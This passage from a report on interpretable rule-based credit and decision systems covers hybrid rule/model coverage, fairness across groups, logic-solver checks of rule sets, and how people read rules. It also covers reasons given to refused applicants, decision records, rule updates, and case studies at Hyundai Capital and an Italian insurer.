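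Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, adapted CORELS, a program that finds optimal rule lists, so that the user can set a minimum coverage, meaning the share of cases the rules decide. Earlier methods, including Pan and colleagues', could give very different coverage when run twice with the same settings. Ferry and colleagues chose their settings on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another. On census data sets for income and employment, rules could decide about 70 per cent of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the opaque model alone. One employment example has four rules, covers 73.0 per cent of people and is 73.7 per cent accurate. Two of its rules use sex or being born in the country, which shows why a lender has to restrict the columns before learning the rules.

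On the COMPAS re-arrest data, a combination of rules and model did better than the model alone. One version puts three rules in front of a random forest:

- no past crimes and aged 30 or over: no re-arrest;
- more than five past crimes and aged 24 to 30: re-arrest;
- one to three past crimes and aged 30 or over: no re-arrest.

The system uses the rules to decide 42.7 per cent of cases, and its accuracy across all cases is 68.1 per cent. Ferry and colleagues suggest that simple rules keep the system from fitting noise in the cases the rules cover. This is consistent with the earlier finding that simple models suit noisy outcomes.

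They compare two ways of building such a system. If the lender trains the model first, it can choose rules that correct the model's known mistakes. If it fits the rules first, it can then train the model with extra weight on the cases left over. This weighting raised the model's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.3 points. A lender that buys its model from a vendor can use only the first approach.

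Decision trees can divide the work too. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, start with an ordinary tree and decide leaf by leaf whether to hand the cases to the model. In the version with a price on each handover, a leaf's cases go to the model if

$$\text{model's errors in the leaf}+\lambda n<\text{tree's errors in the leaf},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in the leaf and $\lambda$ is the price of one opaque decision, measured in errors. Take a leaf with 200 applicants, where the tree is wrong about 50 and the model about 38. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the left side is 48 and the model gets the leaf. If $\lambda$ is 0.10, it is 58 and the tree keeps it.

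Schwartz and colleagues also tried two methods that allow for handovers while growing the tree. Over 15 real datasets, the average errors of the three methods were within 0.6 points of one another. Gaps reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently best. The researchers prove that the simple method can't be much worse than the best possible tree if the model is about equally accurate on all kinds of cases, though the general guarantee is loose, at about 12.5 points. On artificial data where the model's accuracy varied a lot between regions, the other two methods did better. A lender should therefore check its model's accuracy in each leaf before settling for the simple method.

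*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) divides the cases the other way round. The opaque model decides when its confidence is above 0.6, and rules decide the uncertain cases. This may improve accuracy, but it is poorly suited to an audit because the model's most confident refusals would have no readable reason.

Coverage can also mislead when the lender counts it over all applicants. If the rules approve the clearest 70 per cent and the model decides the rest, coverage is 70 per cent but no refused applicant gets a reason from a rule. The lender should report coverage among refusals separately.

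Coverage may also differ between groups of customers. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the difference between the largest and smallest shares of a group that the rules decide. None of the COMPAS rules, for example, applies to anyone under 24, so the random forest decides all of those cases. A person aged between 24 and 30 gets a readable decision only if it is unfavourable.

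Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested four methods on three datasets and found substantial differences between groups when the rules and the model each decided a sizeable share of cases. They also found that, for some people, one system used the rules while another, about equally accurate system used the model. For methods that search for the best rules exactly, adding a limit on the difference between groups reduced it considerably and barely affected accuracy. A lender that may lawfully use the group data has little reason not to try such a limit.

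### When quality held and when it fell

Rules kept the model's accuracy most reliably when they decided only the cases on which the model had little advantage, as with Pan and colleagues' first rule and the 70 per cent coverage on the census data. Quality fell when the rules had to decide every case. In an illustrative credit example from Pan and colleagues, raising coverage from 40 to 70 per cent lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, and raising it to 100 per cent lowers accuracy by another 2.5 points.

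Using real outcomes to fit the rules also helped. Liu and colleagues' ten income rules, with weights fitted to real incomes, kept most of the opaque model's accuracy. Eshbaugh's insurance formula, fitted only to a network's predictions, did worse than one fitted to the actual costs. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) points out that training on the model's answers can substantially raise fidelity. Such training is right for rules meant to explain the model, but a lender that wants to use the rules to make decisions should at least compare them with rules fitted to repayment.

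Rules also kept more accuracy when they came from real cases than from randomly generated ones, as in Kodavanti and colleagues' medical tests.

The evidence on rare outcomes is thin because the Italian study, the closest to a bank's problem, did not test its rules against real defaults. Pan and colleagues and Ferry and colleagues reported overall accuracy on randomly split public data. They did not test on later cases or weight the different kinds of error. Their results give a lender good reason to try partial coverage, but the 70 per cent figure does not show how much of its own lending it could safely decide by rules.

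## Checking that the rules say what people take them to say

The people who approve a rule set may misread it, even when it predicts real outcomes well. Short rules in plain notation reduce this risk less than one might expect.

### A treatment policy and its translation

Shahrzad and colleagues printed both the diabetes treatment rules that EVOTER evolved and a plain-English version by a domain expert, who confirmed that the rules made a meaningful policy. The inputs are yes-or-no facts about a patient, coded as 1 or 0, and most conditions compare two of them. Rule 2, for example, recommends the drug glyburide if

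$$\text{aged 60 to 70}\;\ge\;1.2\times\text{aged 10 to 20}.$$

The inequality is 1 ≥ 0 for a 65-year-old and 0 ≥ 0 for a 45-year-old, both of which are true. For a 15-year-old it is 0 ≥ 1.2, which is false. The rule therefore matches everyone except patients aged 10 to 20, but the expert's version is "any age except 60 to 70".

The paper contains no truth tables, but the entries below follow by arithmetic from the conditions as printed.

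| Condition as printed | Both 0 | Only first is 1 | Only second is 1 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2: aged 60–70 ≥ 1.2 × aged 10–20 | true | true | false | impossible |
| Rule 4: sent by a court ≥ 1.045 × circulatory diagnosis | true | true | false | false |
| Rule 5: aged 80–90 ≥ 2.29 × newborn admission | true | true | false | impossible |
| Rule 6: respiratory diagnosis ≥ 1.86 × musculoskeletal diagnosis | true | true | false | false |
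| Rule 6: 0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × admitted through emergency | true | false | true | true |

Rule 4 matches patients without a circulatory diagnosis, and rule 5 matches everyone except newborn admissions. The expert wrote the opposite in both cases.

Rule 6, which recommends insulin, requires that the patient has no musculoskeletal diagnosis, but the expert's English version requires one. The rule also excludes patients aged 30 to 40, whom the English version includes. Its last condition excludes only Hispanic patients who were not admitted through emergency. The expert translated this as "was admitted in emergency", which omits ethnicity. Someone checking the English version for racial bias would see that rule 6 excludes Asian patients, which Shahrzad and colleagues call medically valid, but not that it treats Hispanic patients differently.

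The printed rule also includes whether a patient is African American, in the condition 0.12 × African American ≥ 0.15 × sent by a court. The condition is false for everyone sent by a court and true for everyone else, whatever their race, so a search for sensitive words would flag an input that makes no difference.

Some of the mistakes probably come from reading "A ≥ B" as "A is present", which overlooks that the condition is also true when both inputs are 0. That would explain the last condition of rule 6, but not the reversals in rules 4 and 5.

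A printing error is also possible. Rule 1 requires the input for a tumour diagnosis to exceed 33, which a 0-or-1 input never can, so a decimal point may be missing. Six of the multipliers are above 1, although EVOTER's grammar requires them to be below 1, so someone may have rearranged the conditions by hand. But no single misprint explains all the differences. Replacing ≥ with < would make rules 4 and 5 agree with the English, but it would also make rule 2 apply only to patients aged 10 to 20. Shahrzad and colleagues printed the same rules and English in another version of the paper.

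Even a correct translation would not show which treatment a patient gets. A 45-year-old who is neither Asian nor Hispanic, has none of the listed diagnoses and had an ordinary admission matches rules 2 to 6, which recommend five different treatments. In this task, each treatment has a weight that settles such conflicts, but the figure omits the weights.

### Checks that a program can make

A *logic solver* is a program that takes a list of conditions and either finds a case that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, use one to look for faults in rule sets. If $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the conditions of two rules with different outcomes, and $B$ lists facts that hold for every possible case, the rules conflict if and only if some case satisfies

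$$B\wedge L_i\wedge L_j .$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". $B$ might include the fact that nobody can be both under 20 and over 60. Without such facts, the solver may report conflicts that could never happen.

The lender's three rules, read as a set without an order, give these results:

| Possible fault | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | an applicant who meets all of a rule's conditions | exists for every rule |
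| Conflict | an applicant who matches two rules with different outcomes | Ben, who matches rules 2 and 3 |
| Gap | an applicant who matches no rule | no missed payments, 25% of income on debt, 8 months in the job |

A gap is harmless if the lender intends the default to cover it. For a rule list, the solver can also check whether a rule can ever fire, by looking for an applicant who matches it but none of the rules before it. If the lender adds a fourth rule that approves anyone with at least five years in the job, that rule can never fire, because rule 3 already covers everyone with at least two years.

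The same checks find two faults in the diabetes rules as printed. Rule 1 can never fire because of the number 33. The default treatment, glipizide, can never apply either, because rule 5 matches everyone except newborn admissions and rule 2 matches everyone except patients aged 10 to 20. To match neither rule, a patient would have to be both a newborn and aged 10 to 20. The expert's last line, "If none of the above prescribe Glipizide", makes the default look like a real option.

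A solver can also find unnecessary conditions. Row 2 of the lender's decision table refuses applicants who have missed at most one payment and spend over 40 per cent of their income on debt. The condition on missed payments doesn't affect the decision, because row 1 refuses anyone who has missed two or more. If the lender copied the whole row into Ben's letter, the lender would be telling him that he was refused partly for missing fewer than two payments.

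These faults are common. Siala and colleagues tested 736 rule sets and trees from widely used software. About half of all pairs of rules with different outcomes conflicted in rule sets from a program called Orange, and 99 per cent did in those from another program, Boomer. Boomer adds up the votes of many rules, so it produces conflicts by design, but they still make its decisions hard to explain. If no rules conflict, a person can read the matching rule's conditions as a sufficient reason for the decision, but finding such a reason can be computationally hard when rules do conflict.

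The rules in a decision tree cannot conflict, because each case follows a single path. But in the classification trees from scikit-learn, a standard software library, about a third of the conditions were unnecessary in the same way as the condition in row 2. Most checks took seconds. Testing every condition took longer, and 57 of the 736 models reached the one-hour limit.

Removing redundancy does not help much if a decision depends on many rules at once. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines methods that add up the contributions of all the matching rules. Rules about the same inputs can match at the same time and make contributions with opposite signs, so a reader who looks at only one rule may misjudge the total.

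### Proving that a forbidden input has no effect

A solver can also check whether an input that the lender may not use, such as sex, can change a decision. Suppose an extractor returns this list:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments, refuse.
2. If the applicant is a woman and debt takes more than 40 per cent of income, refuse.
3. If the applicant is a man and debt takes more than 40 per cent of income, refuse.
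4. If the applicant has held the present job for two years or more, approve.

In every other case, refuse.

Let $D(m,d,t,s)$ be the decision for an applicant with $m$ missed payments, debt share $d$, time in the job $t$ and sex $s$. The solver looks for values of $m$, $d$ and $t$ such that

$$D(m,d,t,\text{woman})\ne D(m,d,t,\text{man}).$$

Here the search is short enough to do by hand. If $m$ is 2 or more, rule 1 refuses both applicants. If $m$ is lower and $d$ is above 40 per cent, rule 2 refuses the woman and rule 3 refuses the man. If $d$ is 40 per cent or less, neither rule 2 nor rule 3 applies, and the remaining rules do not use sex. No values satisfy the condition, which proves that sex cannot change the outcome, even though rules 2 and 3 include it.

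If the limit for men is 45 per cent instead, the solver finds a woman and a man who both have no missed payments, spend 42 per cent of their income on debt and have been in their jobs for six years. The list refuses her and approves him. Unlike a test on past applicants, the solver covers every combination of inputs, including ones no applicant has had yet.

The proof does not cover *proxies*, inputs that vary with the forbidden one. It compares a woman and a man with the same time in the job, but among real applicants, time in the job may vary with sex. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men pass the first three rules, and 300 of the women and 200 of the men have been in their jobs for less than two years, the original list refuses 30 per cent of these women and 20 per cent of these men. This happens even though the lender has proved that sex has no effect on any decision. The lender can find the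 difference only by counting real applicants.

Adding true facts to $B$ can even hide a proxy. Suppose a rule refuses anyone who took maternity leave in the past year, and $B$ includes the fact that only women take maternity leave. The solver then finds no violation, because no man could have the same inputs as a woman the rule refuses.

### How people read rules

The layout of a rule set affects how well people use it. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave people problems to solve using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and *oblique* rules, whose conditions combine several inputs. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, speed and confidence, and users found them the easiest to use. This supports giving reviewers a table even if the engine runs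 a rule list. The best format may depend on the task, however, since an earlier study of games found that users preferred trees to tables.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They invented rules about aliens' meals and medicines, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and analysed answers from 367 people. Depending on the question, participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules, or whether changing one input would alter the result.

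| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second |
| One more term in the outcome | about 2 seconds |
| One more repetition of an input | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 seconds |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. For example, a lender might define "stretched borrower" and refer to it in several rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the concept had a name and a separate definition than when its conditions were written out each time, even though definitions make the rules shorter. Readers may lose time looking from the rule to the definition and back. Loan officers who use a term every day would probably lose less, but the shortest version may still not be the easiest to read.

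More complex rules did not make the answers noticeably less accurate, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for questions about a changed input than for questions about what the rules would recommend. An applicant like Ben is asking about a changed input when he wants to know whether paying off a card would get him the loan.

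Predicting a system's answers is also different from understanding the system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned about an AI's decisions from heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the data that influenced each decision. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In a group whose explanations were 85 per cent correct, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but nine of them predicted fewer than 80 per cent of the decisions. A reviewer should therefore pass a test of predicting the decisions and a test of stating the rule.

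### Whether readable models help people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight inputs.

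People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw a formula could see the reason for this error, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not see one. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula made larger errors than those who did not, and people with no model did best.

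Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout. Two results support this. When the screen flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw a formula also corrected errors better if they had written down their own price before seeing the model. The participants were members of the public reading a linear formula, so trained loan officers reading rules might do better. Still, a lender can easily copy both remedies by having its software flag unusual applications and asking officers for their own view before showing them the result.

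People's preferences are a poor guide to which version of a model to use. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a formula that multiplied powers of 42 inputs to predict loan default. They cut it to seven inputs, then rewrote it as a sentence, a scorecard and a simple count of risk conditions. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect model would score 1.

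| Version | Score on loan default |
|---|---|
| Seven-input formula | 0.885 |
| Sentence | 0.642 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 |
| Count of conditions | 0.300 |

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed these versions, and similar ones for fraud, to 14 people from finance and risk and 20 AI researchers, without telling them how well each version predicted. The finance group chose the sentence in 57 per cent of cases, while the AI researchers chose the scorecard or the count in 72 per cent. The AI researchers therefore mostly preferred the versions that predicted worst. The gap in predictive performance exaggerates how weak scorecards are in general, because the team deliberately used each input's median as its cut-off instead of looking for a better one.

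Between 92 and 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction, but this is an easy test. The sentence begins "Predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low", which reads like a checklist. The classifier behind it combines seven continuous values, so a very low value on one input can offset a high value on another. Someone can know the direction of every effect and still be unable to tell whether the model would predict default for a particular borrower. Several of the inputs, such as interest received and time since the last payment, exist only after a loan has begun, so the rule might help to monitor existing loans but could not screen applicants. A question about the direction of an effect would not reveal this.

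### Editing a rule and testing it again

Shahrzad and colleagues propose a tool that would let experts edit evolved rules to remove redundancy and bias or add safety limits. These edits change decisions only if the system uses the rules to decide. If an opaque model makes the decisions and the rules only explain it, deleting a biased condition from the rules removes the evidence of bias but leaves the model biased.

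Deleting a rule can also create the opposite bias. In the list that refuses women who spend more than 40 per cent of their income on debt and men who spend more than 45, an editor might delete rule 2 because it singles out women. Rule 4 would then approve a woman who spends half her income on debt and has been in her job for six years, while rule 3 would still refuse a man with the same record. The right edit is to replace rules 2 and 3 with one rule that does not mention sex.

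Writing down the intended effect before changing a rule is safer. Suppose the lender wants to lower the requirement in rule 3 of its original list from two years in the job to one.

1. *Describe who should be affected.* Only applicants with at most one missed payment, debt of 40 per cent of income or less, and between one and two years in the job should get a different decision. All of them should move from "refuse" to "approve".
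2. *Search for side effects.* The solver looks for anyone outside this group for whom the old and new lists give different decisions. It should find nobody. If the editor had accidentally moved rule 3 above rule 2, the solver would return someone like Ben. For an edit that only tidies the wording or removes redundant rules, it should find no differences at all. This is stronger evidence than EVOTER's pruning check, which covered only about 300 patients.
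3. *Repeat the earlier checks.* The edit may have created a new conflict, gap or rule that never fires, or given a forbidden input an effect.
4. *Test the wording on people.* Colleagues who did not write the rule decide a dozen cases from the text alone, and the lender compares their answers with the engine's. *Editable XAI* (2026), a study of rules that people and AI edit together, screened its participants with similar questions, such as whether a 40-year-old counts as "old" under a given rule. The cases should include exact limits, such as debt of exactly 40 per cent, and changes to a single input. The colleagues should also restate the policy in their own words.
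5. *Test any plain-English version separately.* Someone who has not seen the original rules turns the English back into rules, and the solver looks for cases that the two versions treat differently. For the diabetes policy, it would have found a mismatch in rule 5 for almost any patient.
6. *Measure the effect on outcomes.* The lender counts how many past applicants the change would affect, in total and in each group. With the same profit and loss per loan as before ($600 and $5,000), approving the new group pays only if fewer than about 10.7 per cent of them default (600 ÷ 5,600).

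The old rule refused everyone in the new group, so the lender first has to try the change on a random sample of them. If 200 get loans and 12 default, the observed default rate is 6 per cent, and the 95 per cent range runs from roughly 3 per cent to 10 per cent, with the top of the range just below the limit. If only 50 get loans and three default, the rate is the same, but the range extends to about 17 per cent, and the lender would need to make more loans before changing the rule for everyone.

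## Running the rules: records, reasons for customers and updates

Every edit creates a new version of the rules, and someone refused under an old version may ask about it years later. The lender therefore needs a record of each decision that is complete enough to run the decision again. Ben's might look like this:

| Item | Ben's record |
|---|---|
| Decided on | 17 November 2026 |
| Missed payments, past year | 1 (credit bureau report, 16 November) |
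| Monthly debt repayments | $1,350 (same report) |
| Monthly income | $3,000 (payslips) |
| Debt share, as calculated | 45.0% |
| Time in present job | 6 years (employer's letter) |
| Rule list | version 7, with order and default |
| Rules tried | rule 1: no match; rule 2: match; rule 3: not reached |
| Engine's decision | refuse |
| Override | none |
| Reason sent | debt repayments too high for income |

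The lender has to store the values themselves rather than a link to Ben's credit file, because his missed payment will drop out of the 12-month window and the bureau may correct other entries. Rounding can also change the result of a replay, since an applicant at 40.3 per cent matches rule 2 but a stored value of 40 does not. The lender can test its archive by replaying a random sample of old decisions every month. A mismatch might reveal, for example, that someone changed how the system calculates income without giving the rules a new version number.

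If a loan officer approves Ben anyway, the lender records both decisions, along with the officer's name and reason. The lender can also compare overrides across rules. If officers reverse 30 per cent of rule 2's refusals and 2 per cent of rule 1's, rule 2 probably needs attention.

RegTech Analyst's *How firms can satisfy FCA redress explainability rules*, a trade-press article about compensation for British borrowers, lists similar contents: the source of each figure, the criteria and formula applied, any manual overrides and the final payment. The article covers payouts rather than loan approvals, but an auditor has to retrace the same kind of steps in both.

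Where rules and a model work together, the record must also show which of them decided the case. AFSA (2026), an association of American lenders, argued in a comment letter that a documented policy rule, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum credit score, often determines the outcome. The letter responded to Colorado's proposed rules for automated decisions. Lenders have an interest in this argument because it makes their models look less decisive. With good records, a lender could show how often it is true.

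### Finding the reason in a rule list

The rule that fired is not always the whole reason. Suppose the lender adds a new first rule that approves anyone with over $10,000 in savings. Ben has $2,000, so he still reaches rule 2 and the lender refuses him. His refusal now depends on two facts, his debt and his savings, although rule 2 mentions only debt. The lender can derive the reason as follows:

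1. Take the conditions of the rule that fired. If the default decided the case, there are none.
2. For each earlier rule that would have approved the applicant, add the condition that the applicant failed to meet.
3. Leave out earlier rules that would also have refused. Ben's single missed payment kept him clear of rule 1, which is no reason to refuse him.
4. Change the listed facts to acceptable values and run the list again. If the lender would still refuse, note the new reason and repeat.

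The applicant with eight months in the job shows why step 2 matters. The default refused that person, and a default has no conditions to quote, so the reason is the condition the applicant did not meet in rule 3, two years in the job.

Step 4 matters for Carla, who has no missed payments, spends 42 per cent of her income on debt and has been in her job for a year. Rule 2 of the original three refuses her because of her debt. If she cuts her debt payments to 40 per cent of her income and applies again, the default refuses her because of her short time in the job.

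*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) converted seven sets of rules, covering software permissions and American benefits, into programs and checked every combination of inputs. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more separate reasons, correcting just one almost never reversed it. In one public-housing case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, but a language model told them only about the assets. The study does not show how many real people this affects, because the combinations do not reflect how often each kind of applicant occurs.

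Arunkumar V also tested explanations by 20 language models. In 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, the strongest models named enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision. This fell to 84 per cent on average when there were four or more reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not detect the failures, because they usually were true. Three small models did much better when the prompt included every reason, calculated from the rules. A lender that wants a language model to write its letters should therefore calculate the reasons first.

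It is less clear whether Carla's letter may list her time in the job as a reason. Regulation B requires reasons that the lender actually considered, and the engine stopped before it reached rule 3. The lender could give debt as the reason for the refusal and add separately that a new application would also need two years in the job.

According to the CFPB commentary, a lender whose rule is to refuse anyone with a credit bureau score under 620 does not meet its duty to give specific reasons by passing on the bureau's list of factors that lowered the score.

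### One applicant, different reasons

Suppose the lender scores Carla with a points system instead. She needs 62 points and gets 56. The points-lost method compares her with applicants who only just passed:

| Factor | Carla | Average of those who just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 26 | none |
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Time in job | 6 | 18 | 12 |

The main reason she was refused is her time in the job. But if debt of 40 per cent earns 18 points, paying off a little debt would bring her score to 64 and get her the loan.

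| Decision system | Method | Carla's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | rule that fired | debt |
| Rule list | smallest change that reverses the decision | debt and time in job |
| Points system | points lost | time in job |
| Points system | smallest change that reverses the decision | debt |

Even within each system, the two methods give different results, because points lost measure how Carla falls short of other applicants, while the smallest change shows what would have got her the loan.

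*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) says the ideal explanation of this second kind changes the applicant's values as little as possible, but adds that giving several different changes may be more informative than giving only the closest one. The "smallest" change also needs a definition. Another year in the job would also be enough, earning Carla 10 points. Cutting her debt from 42 to 40 per cent of a $3,000 income means paying $60 less a month, and a formula can't determine whether she would find that easier than waiting a year. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) criticises methods that make such comparisons using only the distribution of the training data.

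Some applicants cannot reverse a refusal. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), a logistic regression trained on the FICO data refused 56.1 per cent of people, and 22.2 per cent of those refused could not have changed the result by any action the study allowed. A letter listing four reasons for the refusal may wrongly suggest to these applicants that they can reverse it.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine an American bank's proposal to use Shapley's formula to choose which reasons to give for an opaque model's refusals, with an approved applicant as the baseline. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The formula assigns 2 points to each of the first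 two factors, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the card-use figure were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Summaries without exceptions

Rudin and Shaposhnik offer customers a different kind of statement about a model. Each statement is a rule that matches the applicant, and the model must have made the same prediction for everyone in the dataset who matches it. For example, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) reports that the credit model Rudin's team entered in the FICO challenge predicted high risk for all 700 people whose external risk estimate was below 63 and whose revolving-credit burden was above 73.

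To build a summary for Ben, the program starts with his values as limits: at least one missed payment, at least 45 per cent of income on debt, and at most six years in the job. It then looks for the fewest conditions such that every applicant the model approved fails at least one. Finally, it loosens the limits, perhaps from 45 to 43 per cent, as long as no approved applicant meets all the conditions. On average, the summaries for the FICO data had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people. Each took less than 30 seconds to find.

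About a tenth of the summaries covered 29 people or fewer, a weakness that the averages hide. Even if those 29 were a fresh random sample with no exceptions, roughly 10 per cent of new applicants could still be exceptions. The program chose the rule because it had no exceptions, so the real rate could be higher.

A summary is also not the model's reason for a decision, because it can be true even if the model never used the inputs it mentions. This is why Rudin and Shaposhnik chose the word "summary". A summary can only show Ben that the model treated similar people the same way.

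### Whether explanations help customers spot errors

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested this on 8,860 adults. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed each person five invented credit card applications with the lender's decision and paid them for judging correctly whether to accept or challenge it. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for three of them:

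| Decision | All available data | Data used, with importance | The same plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92 | 95 | 93 |
| Refusal that relied too much on one input | 77 | 71 | 59 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant input | 51 | 36 | 31 |

Adding the exact rule made people worse at detecting all three errors, and the drop was largest when the rule itself was the problem. In one case, the algorithm refused someone earning £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. People who saw only the data did best overall, with 82 per cent correct against 75 per cent for those who also saw the rule. But they were less confident that they could challenge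 a decision (72 per cent against 76 per cent).

The data-only group accepted the correct refusals as often as the others did, so it was not just more suspicious. It did have an advantage, because its explanation listed income and other inputs that the algorithm had ignored. The comparison between the last two columns is cleaner, since only the rule differs, but the rule's wording may still have mattered. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the printed rule for one approval required the number of debt collection accounts to be "less than 0.5", where a person would write "none".

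The participants judged invented cases, and the researchers used their own simplified model to decide which refusals were wrong. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on customers to find bad rules. A refusal letter can list the data the lender held, with sources, so that the applicant can correct mistakes. The lender's own reviewers have to judge whether the rule is sound.

### When the rules need updating

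Rules can go out of date because different people apply, or because the same facts about an applicant now predict repayment differently. If the share of applicants that rule 2 refuses rises from 12 to 19 per cent after interest rates go up, the lender knows that its applicants have changed, but not whether the rule has become worse. To find that out, it needs repayment results, which take a year or more to arrive.

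Retraining the model or repeating the extraction changes the rules too. A new list may look completely different and make nearly the same decisions, so the lender should compare decisions as well as wording. If the old and new lists have fidelities $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ to their own models, and the two models disagree on a share $c$ of applicants, then on the same set of applicants

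$$\text{share of changed decisions}\le(1-F_{\text{old}})+c+(1-F_{\text{new}}).$$

If the old and new rule lists each match their own model on 97 per cent of applicants, and the models differ on 2 per cent, up to 8 per cent of decisions can change. Up to 6 per cent can change even if the model stays the same. To see how much of this is chance, the lender can repeat the extraction 20 times from the same model, using resampled applications. If two such lists typically differ on 3 per cent of applicants, and the proposed update differs from the current list on 3.5 per cent, most of the update may be noise, in which case adopting it would change decisions about applicants for little benefit.

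An updated rule list can refuse the same person as the old list but for a different reason. Someone refused for debt in March and for too little time in their job in June will reasonably ask why the reason changed, so the lender should also count the people refused under both lists for different reasons.

Customers also respond to the rules. If the lender tells people about the 40 per cent limit, some will pay off debt, which is what the lender wants, and others will move a loan into a relative's name for a month. A sudden crowd of applicants at 39 per cent could reflect either response, but their later default rate will help show which. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes a tension between making such explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. It also points out that these explanations assume a stable model. If the lender lowers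 the limit to 35 per cent while Ben is paying off his card, its advice to him is wasted. The lender could prevent this by putting an expiry date on the advice or promising to honour the old limit for six months. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, because the people who study the thresholds most closely are often the ones the firm wants to catch.

The lender should extract the rules again when it replaces the model, when fidelity on recent applications falls below a preset limit, or when it adds a product or data source. If it has retired the model, it should track repayment instead of fidelity and, when repayment worsens, train a new model or fit new rules directly to recent outcomes.

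### Loan rules at Hyundai Capital

Hyundai Capital Services, a Korean finance company, has published one of the fuller accounts of learned rules in use, *A Submodular Optimization Approach to Accountable Loan Approval*, by Lee, Yoo and colleagues. The company trains many boosted trees and takes each path to a leaf as a candidate rule. A rule may have at most four conditions, and each must point in the expected direction, so that no rule refuses someone for having too few late payments. The company also removes inputs it could not defend as reasons for refusal, such as use of its website. About 50,000 candidate rules remain.

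Rules required by law go first. The program then repeatedly adds the rule that catches the highest share of bad borrowers among the people not yet refused. It skips rules that catch very few people, because their effect would be erratic over time. It also skips rules that perform differently on a second set of data. It tests the rules against real repayment records, not the boosted model's predictions.

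On later loans, with each method refusing about 10 per cent of applicants, the list caught 66.2 per cent of bad borrowers, compared with 65.7 per cent for XGBoost and 52.2 per cent for the analysts' previous rules. From August to October 2021, the company also lent to people whom the old rules refused and the new ones accepted. Over the following year, 2.58 per cent of them went bad, close to the forecast of 2.54 per cent and below the 3.83 per cent for customers accepted under the old rules. This is unusually good evidence about people whom a lender would normally turn away. The trial did not test the new list's own refusals, because the old rules still approved their usual customers.

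The company reports that lending volume grew by 14 per cent, partly because it approved more people. It also reports that delinquency fell overall but rose by 2 percentage points among customers with credit scores below 700, a group its analysts had always watched. The analysts were reluctant to support the new rules, and the company added rules based on the traditional scores. It now updates its selection of rules every three months and rebuilds the candidate rules once or twice a year. Lee and colleagues do not report how much the list changes each time or whether customers understand it. Seven of the eight authors work for the company, and outsiders cannot check the figures.

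### An Italian insurer's fraud rules

*Rulex Platform* (Muselli, Verda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for detecting fraudulent car accident claims at a large Italian insurer. The insurer had relied on rules from experienced staff, which were hard to maintain after those staff left and quickly went out of date as fraudsters changed their methods. It first automated those rules, then added others learned from past claims. The version described has four expert rules and 71 learned ones.

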